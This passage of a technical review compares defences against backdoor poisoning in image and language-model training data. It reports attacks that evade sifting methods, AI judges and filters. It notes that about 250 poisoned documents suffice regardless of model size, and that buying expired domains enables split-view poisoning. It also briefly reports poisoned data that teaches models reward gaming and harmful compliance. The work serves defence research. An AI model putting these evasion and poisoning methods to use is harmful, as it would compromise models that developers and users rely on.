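A method that looks for clean data can fail much more severely. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested DBD (Huang and colleagues, 2022), which first learns image features without using the labels and then keeps the half of the dataset whose labels fit best. For five of six attacks on Tiny ImageNet, DBD kept over 95% of the poison, so 19% to 20% of the selected half was poisoned, compared with 10% of the full dataset.

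### Keeping the examples the model finds hard

The same two researchers changed direction with ABCS, the method in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. It keeps only the examples about which the model stays unsure for longest, since models soon become confident about poison. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. For an image $x$, ABCS averages the entropy over $T$ epochs:

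$$\text{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = -\sum_{c} p_t(c \mid x)\,\ln p_t(c \mid x)$$

$\tilde H_t$ is $H_t$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each epoch. Averaging over epochs matters because the gap between poison and clean data shrinks towards the end of training, and a selection based on a single epoch often contained many poisoned images.

ABCS begins with ten warm-up epochs, which also set the number of images to keep. In each of the next 40 epochs, it trains on the whole dataset, lowers the model's confidence on images where it is already low, and updates the averages. It lowers confidence by training on softened labels, which in a ten-class problem assign only 19% probability to the image's labelled class and 9% to each other class. This keeps predictions uncertain on hard clean images while the poisoned images stay easy to classify, which widens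 the gap between the two groups. A final model trains on the images with the highest averages.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, or half of the target class for the label-consistent attack. Attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time without a defence. The last column is the average number of poisoned images among 1,000 drawn at random from those ABCS kept.

| Attack | Anti-backdoor learning: ASR | HARVEY: ASR | ABCS: ASR | ABCS: poisoned images per 1,000 |
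|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Blended pattern | 35.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Label-consistent | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0 |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each image) | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.1 |
| WaNet | 60.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| SSBA | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 41.4% | 39.6% | 3.0% | 1.9 |
| Adaptive Blend | 62.4% | 75.4% | 5.7% | 5.4 |

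HARVEY failed against two attacks that its original tests had not included. The low-frequency attack's 39.6% success rate is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 51 points, about what one would see if the backdoor survived almost completely in two runs and disappeared in three. A defender who ran HARVEY once against such an attack might therefore have got either a clean model or a fully backdoored one, with little way to tell which. On traffic signs, both attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time after HARVEY.

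ABCS did much better, and its models were as accurate as undefended ones, averaging 94.4%. It also kept the attack success rate to 1.9% for a blended-pattern version of the all-to-all backdoor, a type that models can be slow to learn.

Yet here too, data good enough for training may not be good enough for a base set. In the Adaptive Blend test, ABCS kept about 28,000 images, including about 150 poisoned ones. A model trained on them had an attack success rate of only 5.7%. But a base set of 1,000 drawn from them would contain about five poisoned images on average, not far below the eight that ruined the repair method I-BAU.

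ABCS also avoids balancing its selection across classes, to reduce the risk of including poison from the target class, although most base sets need balance. It favours difficult images, whereas Meta-Sift does nearly the opposite and selects images that stay easy when cropped and blurred. Difficult images probably include many with ordinary labelling mistakes. None of the main tests used plain label flipping, so it is unclear how many wrong labels a set selected by ABCS would contain.

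The method also works on text, at least for short sentences. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection* applied it to film-review sentences and BERT, an older language model. A rare-word trigger then succeeded 4.9% of the time and a grammatical trigger 12.7%, compared with published rates of 7.4% and 10.0% for SEEP, a defence made for text.

### Starting from ten clean images per class

Adaptively Splitting Defense (ASD), published by Gao and colleagues in 2023, falls between these methods and those that use a traditional base set. The defender supplies ten clean images per class, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10. ASD trains a weak first model with them, adds images on which the model has a low loss to the clean pool, and improves the model as the pool grows. Poisoned images should have a higher loss and so stay out of the pool.

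Two teams tested ASD and got very different results. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection*, eight attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time on average after ASD. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, eleven attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time on average. Most of this gap comes from the choice of attacks. The six attacks that both teams used succeeded 5% of the time on average in the first paper and 9% in the second. ASD barely helped against the five attacks that only the second team used, which succeeded 90% of the time on average.

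Two of those five, CTRL and SIG, are feature-only attacks, and ASD has an obvious weakness against them. A model trained only on clean images still classifies a dog with faint stripes as a dog, so its loss on that image is low and ASD adds the image to the pool. Two others change only the labels, and the fifth, BPP, changes the label and slightly alters the image's colours. The five attacks show that a pool that starts clean can still become poisoned if the rule for enlarging it is wrong.

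Without any clean images, ABCS did better than ASD against all eight attacks in the first comparison. The gap was largest for Adaptive Blend, which still succeeded 34.8% of the time after ASD. WaNet's success rate after ASD averaged 17.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

The defence also needs a way to choose its starting images. If BadNets poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, about a third of the images labelled with the target class carry the trigger, so ten picked at random from that class would include at least one poisoned image about 98% of the time. Meta-Sift could supply ten cleaner images, but the defence would then also depend on Meta-Sift.

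### Asking a model from outside

A poisoned picture of a frog labelled "dog" might convince a model trained on the suspect data, but it shouldn't convince a model that learned about frogs elsewhere. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* uses CLIP in this way. CLIP can estimate how well any picture matches any label without further training. The method gives every image two scores:

$$S_{\text{CLIP}} = -\ln p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x), \qquad S_{\text{model}} = -\ln p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

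The first score is high when the label $y$ is implausible according to CLIP, which suggests a switched label. The second comes from a model trained on the possibly poisoned data for five epochs, and is low when that model predicts the label with very high confidence, which suggests a trigger. An image counts as clean if it is outside both the top 20% on the first score and the bottom 20% on the second, and as suspect if it is in the top 10% on the first or the bottom 10% on the second. The defence then trains the backdoored model further on the clean images and makes it unlearn the suspect ones, using CLIP's predictions as replacement targets.

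Each score can catch poisoned images that the other misses. CLIP doesn't flag a faintly altered picture of a dog labelled "dog", but the suspect model may learn such a trigger quickly. CLIP can detect an unaltered picture with a wrong label, which is hard to detect with the suspect model. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and the clean-up took under three minutes once the suspect model had been trained. Anti-backdoor learning, which relies only on the suspect model, left the success rate of the two label-only backdoors at almost 100%.

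*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* includes a mathematical guarantee for the split, but only for scores that do not depend on the images being scored. In practice, the suspect model trains on those images, so the guarantee does not apply and the evidence for the method is experimental.

The CLIP-guided method also lets older defences run without a verified set. The table shows the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 when these defences used guaranteed clean data equal to 5% of the training set, and when they used images the method had judged clean.

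| Defence | Two attacks with a fixed trigger | Four attacks with a varying trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 21.7% → 18.2% | 30.9% → 25.2% |
| Mode Connectivity Repair | 51.1% → 1.4% | 47.9% → 24.3% |
| I-BAU | 16.5% → 25.7% | 30.3% → 6.2% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 21.4% → 18.8% | 1.1% → 0.6% |

Seven of the eight results improved, though the larger number of images may have helped, and several of these defences performed badly even with guaranteed clean data. The eighth result, for I-BAU, got worse. I-BAU was also the defence that a few poisoned images had damaged most in earlier tests.

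### How far CLIP can be trusted

A defender who uses CLIP relies on billions of web images that nobody has inspected, instead of a small set that someone could inspect. CLIP's training may also have covered little of the subject in question.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* added noise to CLIP's predictions to simulate a less accurate model. The defence still kept the success rate of every attack tested at or below 5% when CLIP's accuracy was only 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Both accuracies are well above chance, which is 1% and 0.5% respectively. The paper also tested three attacks on 17 datasets. The defence worked in almost every case, but the BPP attack succeeded 100% of the time on pictures of house numbers, where CLIP recognised the digit 13.4% of the time and guessing would be right 10% of the time.

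The researchers simulated a compromised CLIP by giving it a BadNets backdoor. In the hardest case, this backdoor had the same trigger and target class as the one in the suspect data, so CLIP's predictions presumably matched the attacker's labels. The attack success rate was still only 0.1%, because the suspect model had learned the trigger quickly enough for the second score to detect it.

BadNets is an easy test, though, since almost every method that monitors the suspect model catches it. On the house-number dataset, where CLIP was not useful, the defence could not detect BPP from the suspect model alone. A defender could face the same problem on any dataset if CLIP had a BPP backdoor matching the attacker's, but the researchers tested a backdoored CLIP only with the BadNets trigger.

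### SCR and its clean references

SCR, the recent detector from Yang and colleagues, still assumes 30 clean images per class. It approximates each image with a weighted average of the clean images, subtracts that approximation, and looks for a class whose remainders share a direction. Models retrained after SCR removed the suspect images had an average attack success rate below 1% on all three datasets, and their accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of models trained after perfect removal.

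The formula for SCR's cut-off shows how a poisoned reference might affect it. Each image in a suspicious class gets a score, which is how far its remainder extends in the shared direction. With $m$ clean references whose scores have mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, SCR flags scores above

$$\bar s + t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{m}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard statistical table and allows about 1% of clean images to exceed the cut-off. For 30 references, this works out at 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose one of the 30 is poisoned and the trigger adds a large amount $\Delta$ to its score, much more than the natural variation. The mean rises by $\Delta/30$ and the standard deviation becomes about $\Delta/\sqrt{30}$, so the cut-off moves to about $0.49\,\Delta$.

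The poisoned reference also takes part in the subtraction. If it makes up a share $w$ of the weighted average for a poisoned training image, it cancels that share of the trigger and lowers the image's score from about $\Delta$ to $(1-w)\Delta$. SCR would still flag the image unless $w$ exceeds about 0.51. By this rough estimate, SCR could often still work with one poisoned reference, whereas a single poisoned image ruined the frequency detector.

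SCR would probably fail if its references were picked at random. At a poison ratio of 1%, BadNets images make up about 9% of the target class, so 30 random references from that class would include about three poisoned images. SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class, because it looks for one class that stands out from the others.

### What each method has to trust

The methods need very different amounts of verified data, but each has a condition under which it could fail. The counts are for CIFAR-10.

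| Method | Verified images | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 20 clean, 2 poisoned | The expert passes poison as clean, or the rest of the poison looks unlike the confirmed images |
| Anti-backdoor learning, HARVEY, ABCS | None | The model learns the poison no faster than hard clean images |
| ASD | 100 clean | The early model fits the poison as well as it fits clean images |
| CLIP-guided separation | None | CLIP accepts the attacker's labels and the suspect model learns the trigger slowly |
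| SCR | 300 clean | The references contain the trigger, or the attack has several targets |

An attacker who knows the method can try to create the condition in the last column. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against such an attack. They point out that the attacker can't know which images an expert will pick, but could still deliberately vary the poison so that the defender learns little about the rest from two confirmed examples. Varied poison might be less effective, and they leave that trade-off to future work. Yang and colleagues did test SCR against an adaptive attack.

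In its own paper's tests, the CLIP-guided method limited the success rate of attacks to at most 2.4% for weaker and partly hidden triggers, and at most 1.2% for images mixing features of two classes. The method did misclassify some images with weakened triggers as clean. Their triggers were too faint to sustain the backdoor in a model that was also unlearning the stronger ones, but a defender who took a base set from the images judged clean would risk including these images.

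*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection* has the most thorough tests, with five kinds of adaptive attack. When the attacker poisoned the images that a model finds most uncertain, success rates after ABCS stayed below 12%. Giving some of the poisoned images random labels was more effective, because it made the backdoor slower to learn. With half of them randomly labelled, the input-aware attack succeeded 30% of the time after ABCS, up from 1.2%. The random labels also weakened the backdoor, which succeeded only 71% of the time against a model with no defence, but an attacker who expects ABCS would probably accept that.

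HARVEY was tested against one adaptive attack, which used many copies of a single harmless image to give the model something besides the backdoor that was easy to learn. The backdoors then succeeded at most 2.6% of the time, though accuracy on clean images fell to between 88% and 92%. This result was a poor guide to HARVEY's robustness, because Adaptive Blend defeated it on both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. That attack dates from 2023, two years before HARVEY, and was designed to defeat a different family of defences.

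## Experiments on language-model training data

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far on datasets of 40,000 to 100,000 images. A language model's training text can run to hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for anyone to read. At that scale it is very hard to get a clean corpus, though a clean sample is still easy to get. Some of the experiments below also raise doubts about whether an individual example can be called clean at all.

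### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining (the first and longest stage of a language model's training) assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, attacking a larger model would take far more poisoned documents, because larger models train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether larger models do require more poisoned documents.

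The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. They scored the attack by how much the trigger phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how hard text is to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and with 250 poisoned documents the rise was over 200 at every model size. Seeing more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

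Two smaller sets of experiments gave the same result. In one, a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poison ratio ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The other set tested fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

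These were fairly simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more poison. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but only slowly. The researchers followed it for at least 1,700 more steps, a little over 1% of the model's full training run.

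### Choosing a clean sample and cleaning the whole corpus

If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the purity formula gives a 99.98% chance that 1,000 documents picked at random are all clean, and a 78% chance that a million are. A defender who only needs a reference set can therefore pick one at random.

Cleaning the whole corpus is a different problem, because every poisoned document the filter misses stays in the training data. The table shows how both problems change as the attacker plants more documents. The third column uses the 100 documents that were too few for the gibberish attack, and the last column assumes that the filter's errors are independent.

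| Poisoned documents in a billion | Chance that 1,000 random documents are all clean | Recall needed to leave at most 100 | Recall needed for a 99% chance of leaving none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 99.98% | 60% | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.99999% |

A filter that catches 60% of the poison would stop an attacker who planted only 250 documents, because the 100 left would be too few to work. But the defender doesn't know how many documents the attacker planted, and an attacker can get past a filter that catches 90% by planting ten times as many. The figure of 100 may also be different for other attacks and for models with more than 13 billion parameters.

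False positives make it hard to check the filter's output. With a false positive rate of 1%, the filter would discard 10 million clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Losing 1% of the corpus is tolerable, but no team of human inspectors could pick out the poisoned documents when at most one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned.

A small clean set doesn't solve the cleaning problem either. A thousand documents can't represent a billion, so a detector that flags whatever looks unlike them would flag a huge number of harmless documents on obscure subjects. A thousand documents are also too few for the kind of long retraining that slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. A small pure sample is very easy to get, but most uses of a base set in defences require more than purity.

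Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a far larger share. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 will be entirely clean only 8% of the time, and the defender has much the same difficulty selecting clean examples as with images. Adding 90,000 clean examples would raise that chance to 78%, but the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues suggest that this would do little to protect a model trained on the whole dataset.

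### Filters that read every example

A fine-tuning dataset is small enough for an AI model to read in full. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a full reading helps against poison with no visible sign of tampering. Their poisoned examples look like short, ordinary answers to ordinary instructions, but a model fine-tuned on them comes to favour a particular subject. In the main tests, this was Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. To measure the effect, they asked the model 50 versions of a "name your favourite" question and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

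The experiments covered 11 defences that work on the data, including a control that removes a random 10% of the examples. A word-frequency filter looks for words that are more common than expected. An AI judge, GPT-5.1-mini, reads the examples and removes suspicious ones. The filter and the judge each had a basic version and an "oracle" version with knowledge that no real defender would have. The oracle judge, for instance, received a full description of the attack, including its target. Another defence used a model to reword every answer in the dataset.

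The table gives the share of poisoned examples that each filter flagged across the four targets. The last column is the attack success rate averaged over those targets and two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Average ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% by design | 58% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 59% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 60% |
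| AI judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 57% |
| AI judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 51% |
| Rewording every answer | none removed | 36% |

The oracle judge, which was told exactly what to look for, flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of the examples in a clean version of the dataset. Using it to filter a mixture of the two would have slightly increased the proportion of poisoned examples.

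The filters were competently made. On a standard backdoor dataset with an unusual trigger word, the word-frequency filter and the basic judge both caught every poisoned example. The oracle judge also caught every poisoned example in two datasets of harmless-looking facts that change a model's behaviour, and in reconstructions of two attacks that hide a code in ordinary answers. The word-frequency filter did less well, missing one of the two sets of facts completely. A defender who had validated the judge on all of these attacks would have had good reason to trust it on the next one, but it would have failed.

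With GPT-4.1 Mini, rewording cut the attack's success from 78% to 24% for Reagan and from 59% to 22% for Stalin, but success rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be chance, but rewording seems to remove part of the signal in some cases. Draganov and colleagues describe the gains from rewording and from the oracle judge as marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of rewording.

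The tests were also harder than most defenders would face. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so a sifting method would have had no clean examples to select. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE look for a minority that differs from the rest of the data, and these datasets had none. The attack still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time after these three defences were applied, but that result is weak evidence of how they would perform on a mixed dataset.

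Another defence shows that the poison is at least partly detectable. A small model trained on labelled examples of clean data and all four kinds of poison identified the correct class about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing everything it did not classify as clean cut the attack's success rate to zero for Stalin and from 66% to 34% for Catholicism, but made no difference for the United Kingdom. Confirmed poison is useful here, as it was for SAGE on images, but a real defender would seldom have thousands of labelled examples from the same attack.

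Unlike the gibberish backdoor, the attack can be diluted with clean data, because its success depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. A developer could therefore weaken the attack by limiting how much of a dataset comes from any one source, but the limit might have to be strict. A version with a trigger still worked when half of its 50,000 examples were clean, and neither the oracle judge nor rewording stopped it.

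Nobody has tested whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong with the examples. Draganov and colleagues say only that the examples look harmless to them. Asking the trained model about its preferences exposed the attack better than reading its training data did. An AI judge flagged a problem in every such test of a model poisoned with the ordinary version of the attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning was much less effective against the version with a trigger.

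### When clean data strengthens poison

In the experiments above, adding clean data either made no difference or weakened the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data made the attack stronger.

In the first experiment, a user called Michael asked for lists of numbers. A copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers under instructions to reply only in German, but the answers contained only numbers. An ordinary copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these examples never replied in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the unmodified model had written for users with other names or no name. The model trained on this larger set replied in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

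Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German replies. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of German replies peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and fell to zero when all were poisoned.

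Two other experiments gave similar results without a German-speaking model in the background.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Effect without them | Effect with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German replies to Michael | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century replies to Michael | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits with a white patch read as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

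In the second experiment's poisoned examples, Michael asks for a bird species and is given an outdated name from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, James and Alice ask and are given names from the same book that are still in use. After training on both, the model often answered Michael's questions on unrelated topics as if it were the nineteenth century. An AI judge decided which replies counted, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient, so the percentages are rough.

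The third experiment used MNIST digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The researchers tested whether the patch would also make the network misread 5, 6, 8 and 9. It did so in most cases only after they added clean images of 0 to 4. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%. The poison was harmful even without the clean data, since the network almost always read patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 either way. The clean images of 0 to 4 spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had not tampered with.

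The effect was smaller for openly bad behaviour. The poisoned examples in this test showed a model gaming the way its work is graded, under a prompt that invited it to. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under the same prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples replaced 80% of the poisoned ones, the rate was 15.7%. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

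### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (listing numbers, say) and the trigger (Michael). If the two always occur together, the model can't tell which of them goes with speaking German. Let $t$ be how much German the model attributes to the task and $g$ how much it attributes to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones that match them closely, training amounts to choosing $t$ and $g$ to minimise

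$$n_p\,(1-t-g)^2 + n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The first term asks the task and the trigger together to account for the German-speaking source of the poisoned lists. The second penalises any German attributed to the task alone, since the clean lists have the same task and no German behind them. The last two represent the model's resistance to change. A name is a small part of a prompt, so the model has to change more to attach a behaviour to it, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. Solving for $g$ gives

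$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + n_c}}$$

An ordinary conversation contains the trigger but not the task, so $g$ is the part that appears as German replies. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, $g$ is 0.03, because nearly all of the effect is tied to the task. Adding 100,000 clean lists raises $g$ to 0.76, close to the 72% in the experiment.

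The regression model gets some details wrong. When the total is fixed and the clean examples match exactly, it predicts a peak at about half poisoned. The observed peak was at 30%, although it varied between repeats of the experiment. The regression also predicts that poisoned examples alone can never have much effect, yet Gemma-3-4B, another small model, learned to reply in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis, which seems right.

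It fits their tests of which ingredients matter. Removing the names from all examples cut German replies to zero in nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions had the same result. With 100,000 clean lists, about 500 poisoned ones were enough to produce some German.

### What this means for calling an example clean

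Measuring contamination rates and sifting precision requires classifying each example as either clean or poisoned. That works for a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, but it works badly for a request from Michael answered with "Swallow-tailed Hawk", an accurate entry from an 1838 book. A reviewer who reads that example alone has no reason to reject it, because the harm comes from a pattern across hundreds of examples, in which Michael gets the old bird names and everyone else gets the current ones. Khaddaj and colleagues' cats in hats pose a similar problem, but there the hat is at least visible in each picture.

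Testing a batch of data by training a model on it can also mislead. A developer who fine-tuned a model on only the 5,000 lists from Michael would see no German and might approve them, then create the backdoor by adding them to a larger collection of number lists. A better test would mix the suspect batch with similar data from other sources, as the developer plans to do. This test would still find the backdoor only if someone asked the model questions that contain the trigger.

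In the regression, $g$ always falls when $n_p$ falls, so filtering out poison never makes the backdoor stronger, but it may not help much. Removing half of 5,000 poisoned lists while keeping 100,000 clean ones lowers $g$ only from 0.76 to 0.62.

The effect also seems unlikely to plant a new backdoor through a small base set. For 10 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, the regression predicts $g$ below 0.01, and the experiments with number lists needed hundreds of poisoned examples. The poison that spoiled I-BAU's repairs reinforced a backdoor the model already had, which takes much less poison than planting a new one.

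A more promising defence is to remove the contrast. If every poisoned example has a feature that marks its source, such as a template or a name, a developer could standardise that feature before mixing data from several suppliers. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. Removing the names gave an encouraging result, but the researchers in that experiment knew what the trigger was.

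Clean data can also hide a problem when it comes later in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained first on code with security flaws, which tends to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. Only 0.1% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but misaligned answers came back on two of the eight questions when the prompt set up a coding task. Replacing the harmless examples with a general instruction dataset gave consistent results. Defenders who retrain a suspect language model on clean examples would therefore have to test it on prompts that resemble the bad data, but they may not know what that data looked like.

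*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen for harmful content and still make a model misaligned.

### Where imperfect filtering helps

A filter that removes 90% of the poison may not prevent the attack if the remaining 10% is enough to plant the backdoor. Filtering works better when the harm grows gradually with the amount of bad data, as when a developer removes text on a dangerous subject to keep a model from learning it.

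O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with relatively harmless questions on neighbouring topics. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A first filter searched every document for a list of technical terms and passed the 92% that contained fewer than two. In one version, a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version removed every flagged document. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

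The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, which also suits a defender picking a base set. The filtered models still did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, and on one form of the biology test they scored no better than chance. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Filtering didn't stop the models from using such information when it was in the prompt.

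This success may not carry over to backdoors. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which filtering out toxic text gave less reliable protection and sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suggest that filtering works better against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, than against general tendencies, which need no such knowledge. Learning to produce gibberish after a phrase takes no expertise and about 250 examples, so it is probably closer to a tendency. The people who wrote the biology documents were also not trying to hide their subject, whereas a search for technical terms would have found little in the examples from *Phantom Transfer*.

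Anthropic got a smaller effect with a similar method. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's accuracy above chance by a third, with no significant loss on general tests. That is a real gain for dangerous knowledge, though a cut of one third would be close to a failure against a backdoor. A stricter threshold can remove more dangerous knowledge, with some loss of usefulness.

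Chen, Tucker and colleagues' results also point to a risk in validating filters on synthetic documents. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones and tested their classifiers on these. A large model with written instructions did best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it only to check the documents that the small one had flagged. Filtering with this combination slightly raised the trained model's score on harmful knowledge, when it should have lowered it. They think the real documents may have differed too much from the synthetic ones. A defender who tunes Meta-Sift on planted poison runs the same risk, because real poison may differ from what was planted.

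Filtering for misalignment in general is harder to judge, because there is no single subject to search for. Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) built a system that reads a fine-tuning dataset and predicts which kinds of misbehaviour it will cause. On models and datasets it had not seen, the system ranked a case that led to misbehaviour above one that did not 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and leading AI models given the same task in a simple prompt scored 48% to 65%.

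They then used the forecasts to clean data. In each round, the system predicted how the dataset would change the model, and a classifier given this forecast removed the examples it judged responsible. The first test used a labelled mixture of half harmless data, a quarter flattering business advice and a quarter deliberately poor coding help. The classifier found more of the bad examples with the forecast than without it.

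The second test used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset of AI-generated dialogues for training assistants, all of which had passed OpenAI's content filter. The researchers measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions about how the models would behave. Training on the cleaned data added less misalignment than training on all the conversations for all four models, though filtering with an ordinary classifier worked equally well for one of them. Deleting half the conversations at random was the worst option for three of the four. But results were mixed when the researchers compared their method with random deletion of the same number of conversations, so part of the benefit may not come from choosing the right conversations to delete.

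The result was weaker in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1. Added misalignment was 0.09 on the test's scale after forecast-based cleaning, 0.12 after ordinary classification and 0.13 with no filtering. The error bars for forecast-based cleaning and no filtering overlapped. Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the forecast describes a whole dataset, while the classifier has to remove single examples.

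## Observations of real datasets and data supply chains

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the poison themselves. A real attacker first has to get it into data that someone else will train on. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a vast literature assumes attackers can do this, and they test whether it is possible.

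### Where poison can enter

Many parties may handle a training example. Someone puts a picture or a page on the web, a dataset maintainer lists or copies it, and a download program fetches it for each user. A labelling firm may add a label, and a vendor may sell the result. Anyone with access to the buyer's storage can then change it.

The attacks that Carlini and colleagues studied need access only to the web page. The researchers assume that everyone further along the chain is honest, but note that a hacked maintainer could send different data to different users. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), adds that some attackers could be among the people who write example answers for language models or rate the models' output, whom developers often recruit in large numbers.

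Data written by a model creates another opportunity for poisoning. In Clarke and colleagues' number-list experiment, the lists looked harmless, but the model that wrote them had instructions to reply only in German. A buyer of such data has to trust both the model and whoever wrote its instructions, and may know nothing about either.

### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Storing the pictures would be expensive, and sharing them raises privacy and copyright problems, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses. If a website's domain name lapses after the list is made, whoever buys it can put a different picture at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data.

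"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" looked up every domain in ten datasets and found the prices of those for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a set of 408 million captioned images, that is about 41,000 images.

The table shows how much $1,000 would have bought in five of the original ten datasets and in Falcon RefinedWeb, which came out after the first version of the paper. The last column applies the purity formula to an attacker who spent the $1,000 and poisoned every image under their control.

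| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Chance that 1,000 random images are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 4% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 0.2% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 45% |
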